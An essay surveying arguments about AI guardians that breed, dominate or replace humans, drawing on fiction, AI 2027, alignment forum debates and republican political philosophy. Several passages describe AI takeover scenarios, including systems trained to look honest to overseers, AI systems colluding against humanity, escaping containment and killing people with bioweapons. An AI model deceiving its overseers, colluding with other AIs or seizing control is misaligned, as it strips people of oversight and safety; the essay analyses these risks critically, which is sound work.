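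People already treat farm animals in much this way. Hens are the most efficient source of eggs available, and the executives of factory farms cared mainly about the number of eggs, so they kept hens in very unpleasant conditions. Farmers also bred chickens to lay and grow faster than they did a thousand years ago, and some modern birds grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Even farmers who are friendlier to their cattle do not let them mate as they please, because too much money depends on the offspring. The cattle may themselves be replaced eventually, since several companies are trying to make beef without them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some people press farms to treat chickens better, but those people do so because they care about chickens, and a wish for cheap eggs would never have led them to do it.

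The AI in the example measures symmetry perfectly and gets exactly what it values, but its criterion leaves out nearly everything that people want for themselves. An efficient agent will give up anything its criterion leaves out for even a small gain in what the criterion includes. This worry is separate from the one about proxies, which is that a score will stop tracking goodness once lives depend on it.

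The argument applies almost unchanged to Mother in *I Am Mother*. "Smarter and more ethical" is a much nicer criterion than symmetry, but the people alive before the extinction were not the smartest and most ethical people possible, so Mother set about replacing them. The argument explains Mother's affection less well. Folded paper animals serve the criterion only if tenderness is the most efficient way to raise a good person, and Mother would then presumably drop the tenderness if a better way came along.

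The argument assumes that the agent wants as much of the valued feature as it can get. A guardian that enforced only a minimum would have no reason to clone the best specimen, and could leave people alone once they met it. But if it had other uses for its resources, it would still try to meet the minimum using as few of them as possible. A farmer who must give each hen a certain amount of space will often give it exactly that much, so a minimum would protect people only if it covered everything they needed.

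### What a machine might breed for

The idea that people might become a machine's livestock is much older than AI. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs were to people (Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*, 2025).

In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the authorities select for physical weakness. Humanity lives underground in identical rooms, where the Machine supplies everything at the press of a button and strength is considered a defect. The authorities examine every infant at birth and kill any that seem likely to grow too strong. With heavy irony, the narrator calls this a kindness, since an athlete would only have longed for trees to climb and rivers to bathe in, and contrasts it with the ancient practice of leaving weak infants to die on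 a mountainside.

Kuno, the hero, has survived the selection despite a certain physical strength. He trains by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room, and so works out what "near" and "far" mean. "Man is the measure," he concludes. He climbs out to the surface without a permit, and the same Committee that refused his request to become a father threatens him with Homelessness, which means death in the open air.

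The criterion in Forster's story is how well a person fits their surroundings, and those surroundings are the Machine. Under this standard, any trait that made people harder to house could count as a defect. The standard also makes the population's survival depend on the Machine's, and the people adapted to it die when it breaks down at the end of the story.

The race ending of *AI 2027* gives a more technical version of this case. A fictional company trains a series of AI systems mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. The trainers can reward honesty only where they can check it, so the systems learn to do what looks good to their overseers. One of them, Agent-4, develops drives to keep doing research and gain influence, with almost no concern for what people prefer. It designs a successor to serve these drives, and the successor strikes a deal with its Chinese rival to build a joint system.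 In mid-2030 that system kills nearly everybody with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

By 2035, data centres and laboratories cover the Earth. Engineered, human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at readouts and excitedly approving of everything. Their approval satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, which presumably come from its training, when it did well by pleasing its overseers. If so, Agent-4 has done with approval what the imaginary AI did with symmetry, by finding a source that is easier to produce and more reliable than the people it learned from.

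Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story to make a risk concrete. They complain that claims about the future are often vague, and say that filling in the whole picture made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. But they also wrote an ending in which humans stay in control, and they warn that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. The creatures come at the end of a long chain of guesses, so they help readers picture the risk but don't make it more probable.

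In a 2025 forum post, *Are we the Wolves now?*, the analogy with dogs is the whole argument. The writer lists four things that a dominant AI might breed people for:

- compliance, so that few people rebelled or thought for themselves
- specialised intelligence, with separate castes for pattern recognition, mathematics and keeping the peace
- emotional calm, which would make people both more contented and easier to manage
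- efficient bodies, which might mean long-lived and healthy ones or merely small ones that eat little

An AI might start gently, by nudging certain couples together and offering genetic changes as protection against disease. The writer is not sure this would be bad, since the descendants might suffer much less than people do now.

The writer offers no evidence that an AI would want anything on this list. Compliance is the most plausible item, because an AI with almost any aim might prefer people who did not get in its way. But compliance may conflict with usefulness. *Living with AGI*, another forum essay, is about a superintelligence that keeps a few happy, obedient humans as caretakers in case its own systems fail. One commenter points out that people engineered to be obedient might lose the ability to improvise, which was the reason for keeping them. The commenter also doubts that people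 would be a better backup than sealed machinery with plenty of spare parts. This doubt repeats the last step of the symmetry argument, in which something other than a human being does the job better.

### How much caring it would take

The number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910, after cars made most of them useless. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite this fall to answer the objection that plenty of horses survived. They say that a similar fall in the human population would be the worst thing that had ever happened to humanity. Some of the surviving horses still had work on farms or in sport, and others belonged to people who loved them. The fall would have been even steeper if somebody had invented an artificial horse that was cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude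 that people could outlast a superintelligence only by staying useful to it or by having it care about them, and they expect human usefulness to run out as the AI's technology improves.

Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI would burn the living things on Earth for fuel, block or dismantle the sun, and get rid of people before they could build a rival to it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that Soares had skipped the main question, which was how much an AI would have to care about people to spare them. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He reckoned that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, which makes a billionth about $100,000. People collectively spend far more than $100 a year on aims that matter little to most of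 them, such as respecting gods they doubt exist. Even a faint preference for human survival could therefore be enough for an AI to spare people, and Christiano thinks minds acquire preferences in too messy a way for anyone to be confident that an AI would lack one.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, made a similar point about security. Soares had said that killing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from building a competitor. Shulman answered that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with a human body, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

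Christiano thought that an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, mainly because AI systems at war with each other, or still fighting for control, might kill people for a temporary advantage. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, came to a similar figure in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort. He thinks that sparing people would probably slow an AI's industrial growth by less than a month. He guesses an 85 per cent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or racing against others. Together these give roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. After allowing for deaths in the takeover itself and some smaller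 factors, he expects about half of all people to die, and puts the chance of extinction at around 25 per cent.

These numbers are products of guesses, but the point about resources is hard to dismiss. Soares did not really dispute it. He said it was moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like human beings. But he would not count it as survival if the AI then built an optimised copy of them, and he suspects that people who set out to preserve nature would do something similar, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals.

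Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. Even keen conservationists might eliminate child-killing mosquitoes and the worst parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to make changes of its own. An AI with a slight preference, among millions, for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might let them develop but steer them toward something that suited its own strange tastes. It might even count nearly all forms of life as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

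The list is clever, but its length proves less than it seems to, because the disasters come from an agent that must follow a phrase and is free to interpret it. Nobody would ask for a paradise for nematodes, and an AI that cared what the people in front of it wanted could ask them.

An owner who loves a particular mare will not exchange her for a faster one, but a breeder who loves horses just as much might, because the breeder cares about the breed. The symmetry argument works against an AI that cares about people as the breeder cares about horses, but not against one that cares as the owner does, provided that it cares enough to make the small sacrifice required. Christiano's hope rests partly on the fact that an AI would have dealings with the civilisation that created it, which might give it the owner's kind of attachment. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that as a very narrow target. Humans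 care in both ways, often about the same animal, so their example does not show which way an AI would care.

Greenblatt draws the line in much the same place as Soares. If an AI rewired everybody's brain to approve of it, he would count those people as dead. But he thinks an AI is unlikely to want to do this. Active wishes to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, add only about 4 percentage points to his estimate of the risk of extinction. He thinks an AI that had picked up a preference about living humans in training would probably, on reflection, come to prefer something less specific. One commenter disagreed, expecting an AI that took over with only some of its human-related goals intact to simulate crude humans who said "amazing work" around the clock. The commenter put this at 99 per cent but admitted making up the number. Greenblatt's reasoning makes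 the office creatures of *AI 2027* less likely, but it offers no reassurance about the other steps, since humans might not satisfy a less specific preference at all.

### Domesticated machines

Other critics doubt that AI would turn out so callous, because people decide which AI systems survive. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that competition between companies and armies amounts to natural selection among AI systems and would make them selfish and hungry for power. In reply, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that dog breeding also meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, since individuals vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Yet it has mostly produced meek and friendly animals, because humans killed the aggressive ones or refused to breed them. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated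 if somebody else controls its reproduction. By that test AI systems are domesticated, since people choose which to develop, release and withdraw, and they tend to choose the helpful and obedient ones.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI systems could be dangerous. An army could breed them to be lethal, just as some people have bred dogs to be vicious. The two writers also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision, or went feral, would be a grave danger.

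Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) think this is still too reassuring. In *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises with nobody in charge. They argue that farmers select animals for traits that don't affect who controls whom, such as coat colour or the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, and people can control animals because people are more intelligent. The three scientists also argue that any imperfect attempt to contain an evolving AI would favour the versions that escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control, and HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, reports that this control must be "absolute and complete".

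Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The example is weaker than it looks, because Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems that have one. Boudry has a stronger argument when he says that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, as medieval farmers were, and that their variety makes it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish.

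This dispute doesn't affect the symmetry argument, which never assumed a selfish AI. A poultry company controls its hens, has a use for them and takes little interest in what they want, without any urge to dominate them. An AI that people had bred to be calm and unambitious might be in the same position if they gave it control of human reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares do need to explain how an AI would gain that power. Part of their explanation is the drive for resources and power that Omohundro expected of AI systems in general. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this theory rests on contested assumptions. But a machine guardian already has the power, often because people gave it.

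Domestication would help more if people could breed AI to care about individuals, but they can only select for what they can observe. In *AI 2027*, the trouble begins when this kind of selection produces systems that look honest wherever anyone can check.

Human Progress's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of this reply, uses the example of a cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels that wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to the diners. The article proposes that AI developers aim for this level of submission, so that docile AI systems could act as humanity's guardians. That may be a sensible aim if machines have no interests of their own, but the fear in the forum post about wolves was that machines would make humans submissive in the same way.

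### No use for people

A machine might also not breed people at all. Raising them takes food, space and decades, and an agent with no use for them would not bother. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence that loved symmetry would not realistically keep humans alive, and their scenario of human farms depends on a premise they consider very unlikely. Soares makes a similar argument about trade, that an AI good enough at rearranging atoms could turn a person into a better trading partner, or into a drone that required no payment.

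Only an unusual AI would therefore keep humans as livestock. Its criterion would have to mention human beings or something close to them, it would have to care little about particular people, and it must not have found anything that meets the criterion better. An AI that acquired its aims by accident would seldom meet all these conditions, which is probably why this literature mostly uses breeding as an illustration on the way to discussing extinction. A guardian that people built on purpose is much more likely to meet them. Its designers would take care to include human beings in the criterion, because otherwise the machine might replace people with something else. But if they included only the kind of human being they wanted, they would give the machine a reason to breed people.

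For a guardian of this sort, it follows almost from arithmetic alone that the people now alive are not the best possible, and none of the replies rebuts this. It is less certain that the guardian would keep people in cheap, cramped housing, since it would do so only if its criterion ignored freedom and comfort and it had another use for the savings. The criterion would rule out replacing people with something that is not human, but only as firmly as it defined "human". The creatures in *AI 2027* are close enough to human to show how much could depend on that definition.

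Whether the guardian would discard living people to make room for better ones depends on how it cared about them. If it were like the owner with the mare, it would keep everyone it already looked after, which would take very little of its resources. It could still choose among embryos, because a child who does not exist yet has no wishes for it to respect.

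## The case that the power itself is wrong

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow, the critic of procreative beneficence, argues that a superintelligent machine would enslave humanity even if it were entirely benevolent. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that computers might one day take control permanently and, if people were lucky, keep them as pets. Most people who worry about this try to make good treatment by the machines more likely. Sparrow thinks they overlook what is wrong with being a pet, even a well-treated one.

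### Living at another's pleasure

Philip Pettit, the philosopher whose work Sparrow relies on, thinks people can be unfree even when nobody stops them from doing what they want. Many people overlook this kind of unfreedom, but the republican tradition in politics has always cared about it. Pettit gives the example of a horse that goes where it pleases, but only for as long as its rider allows it.

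Pettit calls this condition *domination*. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other can make. Since the capacity is enough, a master who never gives an order still dominates. Interference is arbitrary, though not necessarily random or spiteful, when the powerful party can interfere or refrain as it pleases and nothing forces it to follow other people's interests as they themselves see them. Domination comes in degrees because it can extend to some choices and not others. An employer may dominate a worker's choice of clothes and hours but have no say over her religion.

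Under this definition, not all government is domination. A court that fines a driver interferes with her, but it has to apply a known law, she can appeal, and voters can get the law changed. Pettit asks whether people can effectively contest a decision that goes against their interests, and he wants every state decision to be open to challenge from every part of society. Sparrow says that power must be "hostage to reason", meaning that a government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept and lose its power if they remain unconvinced. As a last resort, they can overthrow it.

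A superintelligent guardian could consult everyone and explain each decision in as much detail as anybody wanted, which Asimov's Machines refused to do, but people still could not make it stop. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine would defeat any human attempt to limit its power, which is why they care so much about making it friendly. Sparrow accepts the assumption for the sake of argument and concludes that people would live at the machine's mercy, because only its good will would protect them. He suspects that this point gets little attention partly because technology fortunes pay for much of the work on friendly AI, though his argument does not depend on that.

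He also uses Pettit's *eyeball test*, which asks whether people can look one another in the eye as equals. In a good republic all citizens can do this, rich or poor. Sparrow doubts that staring into a superintelligence's security cameras would make anyone feel like its equal. He expects people living under one to behave as cats and dogs do, working to please whoever feeds them, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how their superiors will react. He notes that many women and employees already know what this is like. However, the test relies on people having a fairly accurate sense of where they stand, and a guardian that raised them could shape that sense too.

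### A machine that could not turn hostile

Sparrow argues that a friendly machine would dominate people even if it interfered only when this served their interests. A dictator who did the same would still be a dictator, because his subjects' freedom would vanish the moment he changed his mind. Sparrow also considers a more modest design, taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the machine finds out what people want and then brings it about, as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea, since people can use an AI as a tool for their own ends. But on the usual assumptions, nobody could dismiss a superintelligence the way a parliament can dismiss its civil servants.

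Engineers might also build a machine that never wanted to act against people and never wanted to change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas about freedom, but he argues that the machine could still harm people if it wanted to, and that this capacity is enough for domination. He concedes that people would remain free if the machine *could not* act against their interests, presumably because it could never form the wish. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing its desires would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own and nobody could then correct it. He is also unsure whether something that cannot form certain desires would count as an agent.

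Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions this last doubt. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them any less of an agent. If Luck is right, a machine could be a genuine agent and also incapable of hostility. Whether it would still dominate people depends on which of Pettit's formulations one uses. In 1997 Pettit wrote that power is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track people's interests as they judge them, and this machine's design would force it to track them. In 2012 he wrote of interference that is "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end", and a good design does not give that person any control. The later wording fits better with the idea of citizens governing themselves, but under it more power counts as domination.

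Luck's main objection is that Sparrow's argument would condemn God. He imagines a perfectly good and all-knowing being who could intervene in the world but may never do so. Nobody could overthrow this being or look it in the eye as an equal, and people would not control its power, however good it was. Anyone Sparrow persuades should therefore hope that God does not exist, even if they believe that God does. To avoid this conclusion, Luck suggests giving up the idea that people should want as much freedom as possible.

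Luck illustrates the point with a future in which humanity has grown decadent with the help of its AI and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. The massacre goes ahead if the machine can never act against human interests, but otherwise the machine prevents it. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the machine dominates people in it. He concludes that people should want to be *optimally* free, which means having as much freedom as possible while some right-minded power could still stop them from doing something terrible.

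Some people would happily accept the conclusion about God. Others could say that people will decide whether to build the machine but don't have to decide whether to create God, and that someone can be reconciled to an existing master without wanting to appoint a new one. The story about aliens shows that domination may sometimes be worth accepting. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, as long as they see the prospect as a threat. But the story justifies much less power than a machine guardian would have, because preventing massacres does not require choosing who has children. People would also depend on the machine's restraint if nothing else limited it to preventing massacres. Luck himself is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master, and Sparrow thinks that the risk of creating any master is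 a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to one.

### Power over people who do not exist yet

An embryo in Mother's vault cannot choose anything, so Pettit's definition does not obviously apply to picking one embryo over another, or to forming a child's tastes before she has any. C. S. Lewis attacked that kind of power in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), though he was thinking of human planners equipped with eugenics, prenatal conditioning and a perfected psychology.

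Lewis argues that what people call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others, including those who come later. Each generation shapes the next, which resists a little and then shapes the one after. If one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because that generation would have settled what they wanted to do with them. Its members would not share this power equally either, so Lewis expects "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions", and he calls these few the Conditioners.

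Teachers have always tried to mould children, and Lewis is glad that they have mostly failed. John Locke wanted children to wear leaky shoes and have no turn for poetry, but real mothers, nurses and children were too obstinate for plans like his. The Conditioners would have far more power than Locke. Lewis thinks they would also have lost earlier teachers' belief in a moral law that bound them as much as their pupils. He calls this law the *Tao*, after the Chinese word for the way, and believes that cultures everywhere have recognised it. He compares teachers who believe in it to old birds teaching young ones to fly. A teacher who instils patriotism only because patriots are useful is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes young birds for purposes they know nothing about.

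Lewis argues that even if the Conditioners are not wicked, they cannot consult conscience about which kind of conscience to produce. For example, they cannot use a sense of duty to decide whether future people should have one. They are left with whichever of their own impulses happens to be strongest, and Lewis traces these impulses to such things as heredity, digestion and the weather.

Sparrow objects that nobody could remove the ruler, whereas Lewis objects that the ruler recognises no standard above its own will. A machine that followed a real moral law because it was the law might satisfy Lewis, but it would still fail the eyeball test. Both could object to Mother, which wants more ethical human beings, because the children learn from it what "ethical" means.

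Joe Carlsmith, in *On the abolition of man* (2024), takes Lewis seriously because he thinks advanced AI might put some people now alive in roughly the Conditioners' position. But he considers the argument careless. Lewis warns that without an objective moral law, all shaping of other people's values is tyranny, but this is not evidence that such a law exists. If it does not, Lewis's reasoning makes ordinary parents tyrants too. Parents could not avoid the charge by teaching only what a child would endorse on reflection, because a small child has no settled outlook to consult. Carlsmith describes children as somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent.

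Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis confuses creating a person with altering one who already exists. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips, and somebody diverts it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to exist. This is very different from breaking into Alice's house at night and altering her brain until she resembles Bob. Suppose also that Bob will receive a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, and that his creator chose him because he would use it to make joy. On Lewis's view, the creator's choice makes Bob weaker. Carlsmith answers that Bob is as free as anyone, since he can deliberate for as long as he likes and nobody is coercing him. Someone who learned that a powerful being had created them for the sake of their present goals could quit their job as easily as before.

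This is convincing, but only for a creator like Bob's, who does nothing after creating him. Carlsmith reasons that freedom depends on things like a person's body, brain, surroundings and abilities, which could be exactly the same with or without a designer. A designer who kept watch over Bob and could alter him at will would be part of his surroundings. Bob would then have the ordinary complaint about domination, and it would hardly matter who had made him. A guardian that chose embryos and then withdrew may therefore be less objectionable than one that took whichever children chance provided and never gave up its power over them.

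Carlsmith thinks that creating people to order can be wrong. A dictator, for example, could fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, and none of them would object. Carlsmith also thinks that how people are influenced matters even if there is an objective morality, because even a true creed would not justify rewiring people's brains until they believed it. He cares whether people consent, know what they are getting into and can refuse, and whether the influence works through argument or directly on the brain.

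He allows an exception for defending others. He thinks it would be right to shoot a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. Using the dart on a peaceful neighbour who loved paperclips would be a different matter. By this standard, the robots in Williamson's "With Folded Hands", which operate on the brains of unhappy people, are tyrants even though they mean well.

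### The designed person

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas asked how people would see themselves if somebody had designed them. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003, first published in German in 2001), he imagines parents who choose genes to give their child a desirable trait, such as a talent for music. If the child comes to love music, Habermas sees no fundamental difference between this and ambitious parents paying for lessons.

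Habermas distinguishes upbringing from genetic programming by what a child can do if she does not want what her parents wanted. Upbringing works through words and reasons, even if she cannot yet follow them, so she can answer back. As an adult, she can examine critically what her parents did and free herself from it, and Habermas thinks that even a neurosis may be resolved through psychoanalysis. But she can only interpret the intention behind a genetic programme. She cannot argue with it or undo it, and Habermas fears that she will no longer see herself as the "undivided author" of her own life.

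He also fears for her standing as an equal. Oppression is widespread, but people can find it scandalous because they know that things could be different. A child's social dependence on her parents ends as she grows up, and though she will always owe them her existence, this does not settle what kind of life she leads. A designed person can never change places with the designer, and Habermas thinks that a community of free and equal people requires that no relationship be fixed in this way. He also draws on Hannah Arendt's idea that every birth is a new beginning. He suggests that people can distinguish what they are from what others have made of them because their lives began with something that no other person controlled.

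Habermas does not think a democratic vote would solve the problem. A state that required certain traits would intrude on its citizens' private lives, and one that only allowed parents to choose them would leave the parents responsible for the choice. He makes an exception for preventing extreme suffering, since one can assume the future person would agree to that.

Liberal philosophers were often scornful. According to Pugh's *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* (2014), John Harris attributed the argument to a "bamboozled mind", and Bostrom replied that enhancement would open up more possible lives than it closed. Pugh thinks Bostrom's reply is too quick, because a person can have more options and still not be free to do what she wants. Elizabeth Fenton accused Habermas of treating human nature as fixed, and of inferring how human life ought to be from how it is. *Rereading Habermas in Times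 of CRISPR-cas* defends him on both counts, arguing that he clearly recognises that genetic engineering could change human nature and does not ask people to preserve it just to keep things as they are.

Pugh's own objections are harder to answer. Curing a genetic disease before birth removes chance from a child's origin just as much as improving her does, so if people need that chance to see themselves as authors of their lives, cures should worry Habermas too. A mother's diet also affects her child before birth, and nobody thinks this ruins the child's sense of self. Some traits, such as a good memory, would help with almost any plan of life. Habermas replies that being unable to forget can be a curse, but Pugh points out that parents cannot be certain that bedtime stories will do good either. If later technology made the changes reversible, people could undo what their parents had intended,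 though a child might spend years in a body that felt wrong before anyone accepted her decision.

Pugh does not claim to have refuted Habermas, and part of the dispute is about how designed people would feel, which hardly anyone can yet report. The part about equality does not depend on feelings in the same way, and it applies even more clearly to a machine guardian than to parents. Parents are at least the same kind of being as their child, and she may one day have children of her own, a prospect she would not have under a guardian that controlled all reproduction.

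Mother seems to edit no genes and relies mostly on upbringing, which Habermas considers open to challenge. But the way it raises children has some of the faults he finds in genetic design. Daughter could not challenge Mother's account of a plague, which she had no reason to doubt, and the second child had no chance to grow up and look back. Daughter does eventually review her upbringing critically, as Habermas describes, starting with the bullets in the cabinet, but only because a stranger arrives from outside.

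### Who is the master?

Habermas had human designers in mind, and a machine guardian may have them too. In Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970), the hero takes most of the story to find the machine's designers. According to *This Perfect Day (Book)*, a page on Levin's official website, a computer called UniComp, deep beneath the Swiss Alps, decides everyone's profession, home continent, spouse and number of children. Monthly drug treatments keep people docile, and nobody is allowed to live beyond 62. War and hunger have disappeared.

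The hero, Chip, avoids his treatments and escapes to an island of other rebels. It turns out that the system uses such islands to isolate troublemakers. When Chip leads an attack on the computer, a traitor in his group takes him to an underground city where the real rulers live in luxury. They call themselves programmers and recruit the rebels who get that far, but only their leader, Wei, may program UniComp. As he is dying, Wei admits that he enjoyed being the one in control. Chip then blows up the computer.

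By Pettit's definition, Wei is the master, and UniComp serves him much as a police force would. It also hides his existence, so people cannot contest his power. The eyeball test gives the wrong answer in this society because people on the drugs have no sense that anyone is above them.

Other guardians have no human like Wei controlling them. Asimov's Machines extended their own instructions, so the power to interfere is theirs, whatever their designers intended. In Card's novel, the settlers who launched the Oversoul are long dead, and only the Oversoul can still interfere with anyone.

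Sparrow doubts whether a machine with fixed desires would be an agent. If it were not one, it could not dominate people any more than a river can. But engineers would have fixed its desires, and they would be the masters of people who could not contest that decision. Once the engineers died, people would live under a rule that nobody could change. Pettit's theory might not count this as domination, because no agent would be left to dominate them, but it is very close to what Lewis feared when he wrote of the "dead hand" of the planners.

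### Parents, genes and culture

Parents also have power that small children cannot contest. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argued in 2021 that parents should be able to dominate their children, because rules strict enough to rule out every misuse of parental power would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need even more than freedom from domination. She therefore asks for the least dominating arrangement that still lets children have these goods. A defender of the guardian could say the same about humanity. Luck notes that someone might argue that humans, like children, are not mature enough to govern themselves, though he does not argue this himself.

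Comparing a guardian to a parent does less to justify the guardian's power than it seems to. A child's weakness excuses the parents' power, but that weakness normally ends, and until it does, relatives, teachers and courts can intervene. A guardian that was always far more capable than people would never reach a natural point for letting go, and if it also controlled upbringing, it could decide whether anyone ever counted as grown up.

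Genes also shape people without their consent, but genes have no will. A drought can ruin a farmer, but he does not have to flatter it. This is one reply to Susan Calvin's defence of the Machines in "The Evitable Conflict". Culture is a mixed case, because some of it comes from censors and advertisers who have their own aims, but most cultures contain rival voices.

Carlsmith accepts that oppression requires an agent on both sides, but denies that this makes nature a better source of people's values. Nature produced smallpox and parasitic wasps, and he sees nothing wrong in principle with making a choice that would otherwise be left to chance. If a guardian picked the same embryo that a lottery would have picked, the child would have the same genes, so it is hard to see what she could complain about until the guardian used its power over her. Adults who wanted to make the choice themselves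 would have a complaint immediately.

### Exit, veto and shared control

If the power is wrong because people cannot contest it, a guardian might fix that by letting them leave, overrule it or share control. Leaving works only if people have somewhere to go that the guardian does not control. Bostrom's singleton leaves no such place, and Levin's islands only look like one. Even a real exit is of little use to someone who grew up believing, as Daughter did, that the air outside is deadly.

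A veto would do more if people could enforce it. The majority rule in Goertzel's plan is not a veto, because the nanny applies it to itself. A real veto might be a switch that the machine could not disable. If any 60 of 100 citizens chosen by lot could use it to turn the machine off, the machine would have to keep the confidence of a large part of the population. But a minority of one in ten would hold only about ten seats and could not stop the machine on its own. Pettit's standard also requires a way for small groups to contest decisions, such as courts that the machine has to obey.

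An effective veto would also weaken the reason for having a guardian. Bostrom and Goertzel want a power that can hold people back when they would rather compete or build something dangerous. If those people can switch it off, it restrains them only while most of them want it to. Constitutional governments manage with roughly this much power. A defender of the guardian could accept that limit, but would then have to argue that machines govern better than people, and could no longer claim that only an unstoppable power would be enough.

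Several machines might check one another, as the branches of a government do. The two rival systems in *AI 2027* make a deal at humanity's expense, so the designers would have to prevent such deals. People would also need some part in these checks, or they would have several masters instead of one.

People who do not exist yet cannot vote. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that each generation should be able to revoke earlier generations' decisions, but not to take that right away from the next. In principle, this is a good answer to Lewis's fear that one generation might rule all the others. But it would fail if the guardian had raised people who never wanted to revoke anything, so the proposal would also have to protect what some philosophers call a child's right to an open future.

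### Mother's handover

At the end of *I Am Mother*, Mother hands over the bunker but keeps her power over it, because her mind also runs all the other robots and could return at any time.

Daughter has some protection, because Mother values her and the embryos, and Daughter has hinted that she might wreck the project. Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees, and a threat like this probably reduces it. But Daughter could carry out the threat only by harming the children she wants to protect, and it gives no protection to anyone else, including the Woman.

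Daughter also takes over much of Mother's power over the next generation. She will choose which embryos to bring to birth and what the children learn, and at first they will have nobody else to ask. Unlike Mother, she will grow old among them, and in time they will outnumber her and be able to refuse what she wants, whereas they will be able to refuse Mother only for as long as it lets them. Lewis credited this kind of obstinacy in real children with protecting humanity from its educators.

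## The case for accepting replacement

A defender of Mother could set aside the question of power and point to the children in the vault. If they and their descendants live well for long enough, more people will have flourished because of Mother than died because of it. Some philosophers and AI researchers think replacing human beings can be acceptable, or even admirable, though few of them would defend what Mother did.

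"Replacement" can mean three different things. In *I Am Mother*, a machine kills the living and raises people selected to be better. Parents could also engineer their children, who would engineer theirs in turn, until no unmodified humans were left. Or artificial minds could replace biological humans altogether. Only the first requires anyone to die early, so objections that defeat it may not defeat the other two.

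### More people than perished

The best argument for Mother's approach comes from total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being. Suppose five people live on an island and can each expect 40 more good years, 200 in total. A machine could kill them painlessly in their sleep and raise six others, who would each have 70 good years, or 420 in all. If the island cannot feed both groups, and the five would have had no children, killing and replacing them adds 220 good years.

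Many philosophers have treated this result as a reason to reject the theory, as Dale Jamieson noted in 1984. Simon Knutsson (2017) extends it to a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, in which someone kills every sentient being on the planet and replaces them with new ones that are very slightly happier in total. The newcomers might be modified animals, brains in vats or machines. Under the theory, this would be right even if the new population suffered more than the old one, as long as happiness increased by more than suffering. Utilitarians often reply that such killing would almost never have the best results in real life. That reply is less reassuring about a machine that could kill everyone and repopulate the planet than about a human fanatic, who would probably fail.

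Total utilitarians have to compare the new population with the one that would otherwise have existed, including all its descendants, so the claim that more people will flourish than perished compares the wrong groups. If eight billion people would have lasted only another century, Mother destroyed 800 billion years of life, and a new population of one billion would need 800 years to make up the loss. If humanity would have lasted another 10,000 years, the new population would need 80,000. Mother's defence therefore depends on the failure of the species having been inevitable, and Daughter has only Mother's word for that.

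The argument would have a gap even with better numbers. On the island, the first 200 years that the newcomers enjoy cancel the 200 that the five people lose, although the five receive none of them. This makes sense only if people matter as interchangeable containers of welfare, like jars whose water can be poured into other jars without waste.

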